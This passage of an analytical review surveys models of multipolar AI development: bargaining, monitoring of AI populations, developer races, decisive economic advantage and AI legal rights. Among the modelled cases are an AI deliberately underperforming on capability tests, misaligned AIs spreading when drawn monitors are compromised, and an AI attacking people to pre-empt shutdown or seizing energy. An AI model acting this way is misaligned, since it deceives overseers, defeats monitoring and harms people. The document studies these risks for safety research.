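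Having several developers could matter most here. Mohseni assumes that the damage people can do grows more slowly than the AI's output. If people could call on a rival AI of equal strength, the damage they could threaten would grow with AI capability, and γ might stay high. They would still need the rival to help, which it might do because it cared about them, because it had its own conflict with the offending AI, or because its developer still controlled it. They could not count on paying it, because by then they might have nothing it wanted.

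### Stopping before it is too late

People who saw the limit coming could refuse to build AI that doesn't need them. Mohseni models this as a choice between keeping today's AI on today's terms and building a more capable one that will renegotiate them. People stop if they expect the later deal to be worse for them, even when some other deal would have made both sides better off. The AI could promise them such a deal, but they have no reason to believe it will keep the promise once it is stronger.

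An AI that cares more about people doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In Mohseni's example, when the AI doesn't care about people at all, they stop in 65% of the later situations he considers even though both sides could have gained by continuing. When the AI cares more, at α = 0.8, the figure rises to 86% because the AI treats people so well in the first period that they have more to lose. It falls to 43% at α = 0.99 and is zero from α = 0.998 upward.

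People also have to know how capable the AI is. If they would stop any highly capable AI, even a well-meaning one has a reason to do badly on tests. Suppose continuing is worth 100 to the AI and testers detect a deliberate failure 60% of the time. Hiding its ability gives the AI a 40% chance of continuing, so it will hide if it loses less than 40 by doing so. A rule that stops development based on capability alone could therefore make the tests uninformative. The model also treats humanity as one party that can decide to stop, whereas competing developers would each have to trust the others to stop too.

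### Which AIs spread

So far the AI's values have stayed fixed. In practice, developers copy some AI systems, modify others and retire the rest. Mohseni considers a population of AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves people a share x_a and keeps 1 − x_a. A misaligned variant leaves them nothing, but monitors catch it with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources, so on average it keeps 1 − σq. Misaligned variants spread when σq < x_a, because they then keep more than aligned ones.

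Suppose aligned variants leave people 0.2 out of a total of 1 and keep 0.8. Misaligned variants keep the full 1 but lose 0.8 if monitors catch them. If monitors catch half of them, misaligned variants keep 0.6 on average and die out. If monitors catch a fifth, misaligned variants keep 0.84 on average and gradually take over. The two types do equally well when monitors catch a quarter.

People may be unable to check advanced AIs without help from other AIs. If the monitors come from the population that they are supposed to watch, some of them will be misaligned as well. Let z be the misaligned share of the population and q₀ the detection rate when every monitor is aligned. Mohseni assumes that the actual rate is q₀(1 − z), so detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread. Setting the expected penalty equal to x_a gives a tipping point:

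z = 1 − x_a/(σq₀).

Below this share misaligned variants die out, and above it they take over.

| Detection rate when all monitors are aligned (q₀) | Expected penalty while misaligned variants are rare | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | None: even rare variants spread |

In the first row, if 40% of the AIs are misaligned, monitors catch 30% of offenders. Offenders then keep 0.76 on average, less than the aligned variants' 0.8, so their share of the population shrinks. If 60% are misaligned, the same monitoring system catches only 20% of offenders, who keep 0.84, so their share grows. This is a problem for plans in which AIs from different developers watch one another, because the population could start above the tipping point if most of those developers use the same faulty training method. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside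 the population of AIs they watch.

Mohseni also questions how much a few friendly AIs could do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hoped that the aligned members of a large AI population would speak up for people. In Mohseni's model, each AI that cares about people would prefer that another AI support them. The most generous one provides the support, so it grows more slowly than the others and its share of the resources shrinks. If even one AI with resources cares too little, the human share eventually falls to x_h or below. But AIs in this part of the model can only give resources away. A real ally might instead expose a crime or help to punish it, which would leave the selfish AIs worse off.

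The result depends heavily on the assumption that AIs grow by keeping resources. Today a model spreads because its developer and customers choose it, and Mohseni counts it as a penalty when they drop a misaligned one. This kind of selection is closer to breeding dogs than to evolution in the wild, and it could favour AIs that treat people well. It becomes less reliable if customers can't tell which AIs do, or if AIs begin to pay for their own copies.

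Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it needs people less and gains bargaining power, while people lose more from a conflict and the AI loses relatively less. He uses his model to work out the consequences of these changes, but doesn't show that they will happen. The assumptions are plausible, but the first could fail if the economy keeps creating new tasks that only people can do. To become fully independent, AI would have to do all the work people do, and robots would have to build and maintain the chips, power plants and factories it runs on.

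### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* without assuming any bargaining between people and AI. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they can't function without human work. They think the second reason may matter more, although it is easy to overlook because nobody has lived in a society that could run without human work.

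In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A café sells coffee to ordinary people because they have wages to spend. If AI did their work, they would lose most of that income, and businesses would have less reason to provide what they want.

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gave rulers a reason to educate them and grant them political rights, and it meant that police or soldiers could refuse an order. Governments that live on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state to become less responsive in a similar way if it lives on taxes from AI companies and has automated its police and army. The comparison has limits, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained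 one.

Ideas needed people to spread them, which protected people from harmful culture. An ideology that ruined its followers usually disappeared along with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going whatever happened to its followers.

This can happen even if every AI obeys its instructions. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in its chain of command worries about a rival that has removed them. Competition between developers raised the human share in Mohseni's model, but here it helps push people out of decision-making.

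One system may fail to correct another. If the economy stops paying people, the state can tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Economic power can also corrupt the system that is supposed to check it, as when tobacco companies spent decades influencing both governments and public attitudes. And because there are separate incentives to replace people in the economy, the state and culture, all three could change at about the same time.

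People might stay rich but lose control over where the economy is going. In a more severe case, AI-run businesses might bid up land and energy until people can't afford them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By that standard, people can depend on AI and leave some decisions unsupervised without being permanently disempowered.

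*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of a related problem in how people use chatbots today. It examines whether conversations leave users with a distorted view of reality or with judgements that aren't really their own, but it doesn't treat relying on an AI's advice as harmful in itself. This problem is much smaller than the loss of control over a state, but the two could be connected if people who rely on AI in this way outcompete those who don't.

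### Who would lose control?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička criticises the gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes things worse. The workers AI displaces will often be skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise resistance than the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

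People will probably resist, but whether they succeed depends on their leverage. Hollywood's writers had leverage when they struck over the use of AI in 2023 because the studios still needed them. A strike by workers whom nobody needs wouldn't cost an employer anything. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that a state with advanced AI might be able to predict and stop unrest. Resistance therefore looks most promising before AI has replaced the people who would have to organise it.

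The most detailed criticism comes from Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that some will still own capital, which AI can invest for them. If AIs earned wages, competition from newly made copies might push those wages down to the cost of running an AI, and governments could tax whatever was left. People would therefore still own the wealth, though it might be concentrated among a small number of them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes special companies through which AI agents could act, defends its proposal with a related argument that the profits from automation have to go somewhere whether or not such companies exist, and that protection against most kinds of disempowerment has to be political.

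Ownership may be less secure than this suggests. Someone who loses her savings today can still work, whereas someone who lives entirely on dividends depends on the state to enforce her claim. Formal ownership can also outlast real control. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, although he doesn't decide how to spend them. However, English kings lost their power through a civil war, an execution and a revolution, which looks more like an open takeover than a gradual drift.

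Davidson also asks how the people at the top would lose control. There may be only a few dozen of them, running two or three governments and a handful of AI companies. If their AIs were honest, they would get a clear warning and have every reason to cooperate. He guesses that everyone losing power while AI does what its developers intend is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Davidson addresses the core argument directly, unlike the thoughtful readers described in a follow-up post, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, who tend to avoid it.

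He tried to devise a scenario in which everyone loses, and found it more convincing than he had expected. It has about 20 leading AI companies, hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their models, and several rival blocs of countries. The AIs don't seek power, but they flatter their users and play down distant risks, and companies that sell them do better than companies that sell honest ones. People who see the problem use AI less and start fewer companies, so they gradually lose influence. With so many competitors, nobody can stop the process alone. A few dominant developers could stop it much more easily, but everyone else would then have to rely on those developers to act in the public interest.

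## Models of racing developers and lasting leads

In Davidson's scenario of gradual loss, hundreds of firms compete, and any firm that held back would fall behind the others. The same pressure could arise much earlier, while developers are still trying to build the first very powerful AI. A team that stops to test its system may lose to one that doesn't. Having many developers could therefore make AI more dangerous at the start, even if it helps protect people later.

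In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) present a simple model of a race to build the first AI. They assume that this AI will be extremely powerful, so the winner takes all, and the only question is how careful the winner is.

### When caution costs speed

Each of n teams has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Suppose team A has capability 1.4 and chooses safety 0.9, while team B has capability 1.1 and chooses safety 0.5. Team B wins by 0.6 to 0.5 although it is less capable, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

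A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the teams' enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The easiest case is one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those a disaster is now more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the two are equal, which happens at

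s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, the teams take full precautions. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take full precautions, while five teams choose a safety level of s = 0.4 and face a 60% chance of disaster.

The formulas for the other cases are longer. The following table gives the chance of disaster at μ = 2, depending on what the teams know about capabilities:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
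|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk, and here more teams always increase it. Knowledge also increases the risk, which is more surprising. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by being reckless. A team that doesn't know how strong it is has an average chance of winning, so it has something to lose by taking risks.

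When every team's capability is public, the most capable team wins, but the size of its lead limits how careful it can be. Suppose e = 0.5 and the leader is 0.3 ahead in capability. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the second team can win by lowering its own to just under 0.5. Winning that way is worth nearly 0.5 to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so it lowers its safety level. If the leader chooses 0.6 instead, the second team would have to drop to 0.3 to win, which is worth 0.3, the same as letting the leader win. The leader's safety level therefore settles at its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With n teams, the average lead is μ/(n + 1), so it shrinks as more teams enter. At μ = 2, it is about 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

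Both patterns have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams makes the race safer. With skill at μ = 5 and enmity at e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. When skill matters little and enmity is moderate, publishing every team's capability can be safer than letting each team know only its own. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if they are private, although it is lowest, at 50%, when no team knows even its own capability.

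Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would usually help. That follows from their assumptions, but their model includes only one AI. In a multipolar world the losing teams would release their systems too, and a single failure might be enough for a disaster. If five AIs each have an independent 90% chance of being safe, the chance that at least one isn't is 41%. But the safe AIs might contain the unsafe ones, which the model doesn't allow for. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, although some precautions make a product more reliable and therefore easier to sell.

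Changing what the winner gets would also change the result. The model treats enmity (e) as a fixed attitude, but it also depends on what the winner can do to the losers. If the others can copy the winning AI within a few months, losing harms them little. With five teams that know nothing and μ = 2, every team takes full precautions once e falls to 0.4. How dangerously developers race may therefore depend on how long they expect a lead to last.

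### Whether one economy could outgrow the rest

Most discussions of lasting leads concern weapons. Davidson considers a peaceful route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative. He imagines a country that invades nobody and grows until it produces more than 99% of the world's output.

This cannot happen if all countries grow at the same exponential rate. An economy that starts twice as large as another stays twice as large. But once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output, which pays for still more workers. Davidson argues that growth would then speed up over time, and he illustrates it with the equation

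Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time and k sets the pace. An economy that follows this equation grows at a rate of kY, so doubling its size doubles its growth rate. With k = 0.01 and starting sizes of 2 and 1, the gap widens as follows:

| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
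| 45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |

The larger economy's output becomes infinite in the equation at t = 50, so the equation can describe only growth before physical limits take over. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

He then raises several objections to his own argument. The first is that countries trade, so the economy that matters is the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the other countries traded among themselves, they would form an economy three times as large and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (A quarter share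 can't grow eightfold, but if US output relative to everyone else's rose from 1:3 to 8:3, its share would be 73%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

Supply chains are the next difficulty, because no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on firms in many countries. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, makes chip-printing machines that the United States would have to learn to build from scratch. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and could recover quickly if its economy was doubling every year or faster. It could also separate from the others gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

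This answer depends on the two sides losing equally. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output and cutting off trade reduces its output to a third, but the others lose only a quarter of theirs. The leader then produces 20% of the original world total and the others produce 30%, so the others can now outgrow the leader. A country that leads in AI software but buys its chips and machines abroad could easily be in this position.

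Davidson takes most seriously the objection that technology spreads from the leader to its rivals. A leader has to discover each new technology, whereas followers can copy it, which is partly how Japan and China grew so fast in the twentieth century. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on American training methods for its R1 model. Even OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, made similar models easier to build because it included a graph of how performance rose with computing time. Rivals can also train on the answers of any AI on sale, or buy a robot and take it apart.

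The leader's own companies would also spread its technology. If the United States had the best AI and Germany had factories, an American AI company could earn a great deal by telling German workers how to build advanced robots, but the robots would then be in Germany. If several American companies competed for the work, the German factory owners might keep most of the profit, whereas a single company could charge a monopoly price. Competition between developers in one country therefore helps other countries keep up, which is a reason to think that multipolar development could sustain itself.

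To prevent this, a government would have to stop its companies from making many profitable sales, at a cost to its own citizens. Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the world only through a deliberate and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He suggests that a small group that had seized power with the help of obedient AIs might make this effort for its own benefit, but that it is more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their existing controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries.

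His last objection resembles Hanson's and Grace's argument that people who join in robbing a minority have to wonder whether they will be next. If 51 people out of 100 leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Knowing this, the 51 might prefer never to start. But a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away. Davidson finds both answers convincing. The second is worrying because it requires a government that nobody inside the country can resist.

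A temporary lead could also become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns yet. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that took most of the rest could stay ahead even after everyone else had caught up in technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of these resources.

Davidson thinks a single company is less likely to outgrow the world, but he does not rule it out. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI, and would have to use it to build physical equipment before a rival caught up. In his example, the company starts with $1 trillion of equipment and a nine-month lead, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of equipment. If the company's equipment doubled every month, it would end with $512 trillion. He would bet against this because he had estimated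 that, soon after AGI, equipment would take about a year to double, but he later judged the scenario somewhat more plausible. A company could keep its technology to itself more easily than a country could, because it wouldn't have to restrain competing firms, but it would need its government not to intervene.

The essay deliberately leaves out military responses, so it shows at most how a country could become extremely rich. Wealth alone may not bring control. The American economy is many times the size of Russia's, but Russia's nuclear weapons still limit what the United States can force it to do.

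### Whether rivals can copy fast enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to Davidson that copying may be too slow to matter. Suppose the leader's AIs make progress a hundred times as fast as people do. If a rival's engineers need six months to take apart a new robot and learn to make it, the leader will have made fifty years of progress by then, and the copy will be obsolete. Spying would also become harder, because AIs would have replaced the people who know the secrets.

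Davidson answers that the rivals would also have AIs, either their own or rented from the leader's companies. If AI makes designing a robot a hundred times faster, it should also speed up reverse-engineering an existing one. Both agree that the leader would have an enormous advantage while its rivals had only human engineers, but they disagree about how long that period would last and how quickly the leader could build up its industry during it. A six-month lead would be decisive if factories doubled every month, but not if they doubled every two years.

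Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could gain such an advantage even if AI improved gradually. He reasoned that an industrial-era army with technology thirty years ahead of its opponent's would usually have won. If AI speeds up progress by a factor of ten to a hundred, a lead of four months to three years might be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common.

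He later withdrew this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in years with a lead measured in ideas. If the leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival acquires 50 a year, the leader is two years ahead. If everyone then makes progress ten times as fast, the rival acquires 500 ideas a year, and the same 100 ideas put the leader only about ten weeks ahead. To stay two years ahead, it would need 1,000 such ideas. Faster progress therefore shortens both the lead that a project needs and the lead it has.

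The effect depends on where the progress comes from. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. If each car relies on its own engine, the first stays three seconds ahead and the distance between them grows. If a strong wind provides most of the push for both, the first car gains little distance and its lead in seconds shrinks. The wind represents discoveries that everyone can use. A project that makes only a tenth of the important discoveries will find it very hard to stay years ahead of the rest. He guesses that a company making about 30% of them at the start of a transition lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage.

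This correction strengthens the case that multipolar development can last, as long as developers keep learning from one another. The case is weaker if the leading developers stop publishing and use their best AIs only internally, because each would then rely more on its own research. The actual gap in capabilities between developers would also be larger than the one outsiders can measure.

The correction does not rule out dominance by a large country. Christiano, who doubted in 2014 that a single AI project could take over, told Kokotajlo that a major power might well pull far enough ahead to win a war. He considered this much less plausible for a company. Kokotajlo answered that a company would not have to fight its government if lobbying and other political influence could give the company control of it.

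### What decides whether a lead grows

Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree partly because they make different guesses about how quickly copying, learning and investment would work. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Sytsma (2026) puts these processes into one model and tries thousands of combinations. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself and keeps growing, so that nothing the follower can realistically do will restore the balance. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, it doesn't imply that the leader could force anyone to obey.

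The model has two economic blocs and tracks three gaps between them: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. In half of the simulations, other capital builds up slowly, and the model tracks that gap too. Better AI is more useful, so a bloc uses it more widely. Wider use gives the bloc experience that helps it improve its AI, and raises its income, part of which pays for more hardware. The follower narrows the gaps by copying the leader's technology and building its own data centres.

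In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and only the first two gaps matter. Suppose both stand at 10, and copying and catching up reduce each of them by 20% a year. Suppose also that each gap adds 10% of its own size to the other. Each gap then loses 2 and regains 1, so the lead fades. If each adds 30% to the other instead, it loses 2 and regains 3, so the lead grows, although the follower is copying as fast as before. In Sytsma's notation, λₓ and λ_z are the rates at which the two gaps change on their own (here −0.2), and β and ρ are the strengths of the two links between them. The lead fades only if

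λₓ + λ_z < 0 and λₓλ_z > βρ.

In the first example, 0.04 is greater than 0.01, but in the second it is less than 0.09. A leader can therefore extend its lead even if its AI never speeds up AI research, as long as the leader learns enough from using AI widely. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel.

The second route to a growing lead begins when chips or electricity run short. The shortage limits how widely the leader can use its AI, but the leader still earns more than the follower. It can therefore build more data centres, learn more from using them and earn still more. The shortage then protects the leader because the follower cannot afford to keep up.

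The third is an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up building the next AI. In the model, this makes λₓ positive, so the technology gap grows by itself. No realistic amount of copying in the rest of the model can stop it.

Nobody knows how strong these effects are, so Sytsma ran the model many times with randomly chosen values (a Monte Carlo method). The leader started with an advantage lasting 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and each run then covered twenty years. The published shares correspond to 4,000 runs, and some of these shares appear below. A hundredfold gap means the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's.

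| Head start | Speed at which other capital builds up | Lead fades | Lead grows, but stays below a hundredfold gap | Hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

The lead faded in 21% of all runs, grew more slowly and stayed below a hundredfold gap in 28%, and reached a hundredfold gap in 51%. A longer head start hardly changed how often the lead faded, but it made the growing leads much larger. The slower-growing leads were often small, with the leader's income on average only about 30% higher than the follower's after twenty years.

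These percentages depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the values, so they aren't the chances that one bloc will dominate. The values of λₓ ranged from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five draws in eight were positive, and every run with a positive value ends in a growing lead. The choice of range therefore determined most of the result. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λₓ. Another 80 reached it through investment in hardware, and only two through the development flywheel.

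The remaining runs, about 1,500 of the 4,000, should have had a negative λₓ, meaning that the technology gap would have closed if nothing else had added to it. In more than half of these, the lead faded, and only 82 reached a hundredfold gap. So in this model, lasting dominance is uncommon unless the leader can use its AI to improve its AI in a way that the follower can't share.

The upper limit of 0.50 depends on three guesses. Sytsma assumes that automating AI research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would improve the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the speed-up would last as a gap between the blocs despite copying. If only a tenth of it lasted, the upper limit would be about 0.21, and about 41% of draws would be positive instead of 63%. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about how much would last, and the simulation cannot resolve this. Evidence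 on how much AI speeds up AI research, and how quickly rivals match the results, could narrow the range.

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The stronger of two strategies, which he calls full-stack denial, restricts the leader's supply of chips and slows its research. The weaker one limits where the leader can sell its AI, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The table shows how often each strategy, at its full strength, prevented a hundredfold gap within the twenty years:

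| Cause of the growing lead | Full-stack denial | Limits on where the leader can sell |
|---|---|---|
| AI that improves AI | 12% | 1% |
| Hardware investment or the development flywheel | 93% | 19% |

Timing mattered most when AI was improving AI. In these runs, a follower that used full-stack denial while the gap was still small prevented a hundredfold gap about a quarter of the time, twice as often as one that waited until the gap was fivefold. When the lead came from investment and use, strong measures still worked if they came late, but weaker ones lost much of their effect.

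The figures for late action probably overstate how much it would help. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income may not be able to cut off the leader's chips unless it controls part of the supply chain, and the leader might retaliate. Preventing a hundredfold gap would also be only a modest success, since the leader could still be fifty times as rich. The advice to act early is difficult to follow because a lead that is about to grow enormously looks much like one that will fade.

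Sytsma assumes that AI does what its operators want. He leaves out alignment failures, misuse and loss of control, and warns that the results hold only if people avoid them. He also leaves out alliances and political responses. The model can therefore help show whether AI development will stay divided between two blocs, each with any number of developers, but not whether either bloc would restrain its own AI or be restrained by the other.

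### Whether to race for the lead

In Armstrong's model, a team that is far ahead can be careful because its rivals can't catch up without taking extreme risks. But the more valuable the lead, the harder every team competes for it. At e = 0.4, a team with a lead of 0.4 takes full precautions. If the teams come to believe that the winner will dominate the losers permanently, e might rise to 1, and a team with the same lead then chooses a safety level of only 0.4. A government that announces a race for dominance is likely both to widen the lead, which makes the leader safer, and to raise the stakes, which makes it less safe.

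The best-known case for racing is *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expects superintelligence to give its first owner an overwhelming military advantage, and argues that the United States and its allies must build it before China does. He also argues that a longer lead is safer, because a country that is a year or two ahead can slow down at the most dangerous moment to check that its AI is under control, while one that is only two months ahead can't. He therefore emphasizes preventing the theft of trained models and research secrets.

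His argument is consistent with the model's result about leads, and it doesn't require the leader to be virtuous, only to want to survive. But it holds only if the leader uses part of its lead for caution. A government that expects to win total dominance might keep the whole lead, especially if it cannot tell how far behind its rival is. The argument also depends on the rival's effort staying more or less fixed. If American racing leads China to race harder, the United States may end up with the same lead but less time to solve the same safety problems.

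*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects Aschenbrenner's position for reasons of self-interest. It argues that the winner might not be able to dominate the losers, that a race would leave less time for safety research and make nuclear war more likely, and that cooperation could secure most of the benefits at much lower risk. This case would be weaker if countries couldn't check that the others were keeping an agreement, because a country that slowed down might then lose the race.

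*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes how a race could lead to war. Governments can count missiles but have no comparable way to measure AI capability, so both sides in a crisis might believe they would win. If a country feared that its rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles, it could be tempted to strike first or to let AI make launch decisions, even if the fear was mistaken. Such automation has precedents, notably the Soviet "dead hand" system. According to the essay, China also does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If so, an American race could create the competitor it is supposed to defeat.

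Aschenbrenner and his critics agree that a close race between hostile powers is dangerous. He would widen the leader's advantage, while they would try to reduce the hostility. Davidson's and Sytsma's work bears on which approach is more practical. If rivals can copy quickly, a lead is hard to keep and losing it is bearable, which favours cooperation. If AI can improve itself in secret, the first developer to achieve this might gain a lasting lead. That makes racing more tempting, but it also makes the consequences worse if the winner has cut corners.

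Kokotajlo, who takes the possibility of a lasting lead more seriously than Davidson does, favors slowing the race. According to a Lawfare podcast, he and his co-authors propose in their policy roadmap *AI 2040* that the United States and China should be highly transparent about their AI research. In Armstrong's model, teams usually take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, but they choose their safety levels independently and cannot enforce promises. Transparency could make an agreement enforceable if it also showed what precautions each side was taking. Armstrong and his co-authors suggested that teams might sometimes be safer if they kept their capabilities secret, but added that secrecy could make it harder for them to trust one another enough to reach an agreement.

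## Law, liability and reputation for AI agents

Courts deter people by threatening to take away something they value, such as money, liberty or a licence to trade. An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on someone's behalf, has none of these today, and its owner can delete it at any time. Some legal scholars therefore propose giving agents something to lose. Other proposals are to hold the owner liable, or to try to build agents that need no punishment.

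### Rights that give an AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law puts companies and their AIs in conflict. A company owns its AI and may shut it down or retrain it for any reason. If the AI's goals overlap 40% with the company's and a replacement's would overlap 80%, the company will want to replace it. An AI that can plan will foresee this and have a reason to act first. The company gets the whole benefit of the shutdown, but the AI might retaliate against anyone likely to side with the company, which could be everyone.

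They model this as a game in which people and the AI each choose whether to attack, meaning to try to disable the other permanently, or to leave the other alone. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. So the AI attacks no matter what people do, and people attack for the same reason. Each side ends up with 1,000, although both could have had 3,000 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

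Threatening this AI with punishment does not deter it, because it expects to be deleted whether or not it behaves. By contrast, Thompson's AI could avoid a sanction by buying its zinc.

Salib and Goldstein find that a right not to be deleted is a fragile solution. Suppose the law forbids deletion, so people put the AI to work for them instead, and obeying gives the AI 1,500 and people 3,500. The AI prefers this to fighting, and people prefer it to leaving the AI alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 rather than 5,000, this arrangement would be impossible. The AI would need at least 1,000 to stay peaceful, leaving people with at most 2,999, less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. People also give something up by granting such a right, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it eventually.

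They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations already can. A peace treaty between people and an AI would be worthless, because if one side broke it and won, no court would survive to punish that side. But a court could enforce a deal in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. In their example of a single sale, each side gets a payoff of 3 if both keep the bargain. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5. If a court can award damages, cheating yields only 2, so both sides keep the bargain.

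A payoff of 3 is tiny compared with 5,000, but trade can continue, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001. The choice then looks like this:

| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI trades | 0 / 5,000 | over 5,000 / over 5,000 |

Each side now does best by trading if it expects the other to trade, but still does best by attacking if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein think granting the AI rights would help here too, because it would show the AI that people intended to trade.

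The figure of 1,667 trades leaves out discounting. They say discounting would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but if it is steep enough, no number will be sufficient. With a discount factor of δ, an endless series of trades worth 3 each has a value of 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.999, the value is only 3,000. Larger trades lower the threshold, to 0.94 if each trade is worth 300. Rights can therefore keep the peace only if the AI is patient and its trade with people is large compared with what it could seize.

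In the model, an attack is also worth 5,000 in total, no matter when it happens. A real AI could trade for years, keep its earnings and then attack. Salib and Goldstein recognise that an AI might spend its wealth on weapons or on making itself more capable. They would therefore deny AIs the right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight or to keep all their activities private. Courts could also stop recognising an AI's property and contracts if it used its wealth to become more dangerous. That penalty would work only on an AI that already owned something, which is why Salib and Goldstein treat rights as the foundation for duties.

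They accept that the argument fails for an AI that needs nothing from people. How soon an AI reaches that point may depend on what it is short of. If it lacks chips, it can hire people, who don't need chips to live, to maintain its servers and use the chips this frees for more valuable work. But if it lacks energy, keeping workers alive uses up the resource it wants most, so it does better to seize the power stations and let people starve. Mohseni's model has a similar limit.

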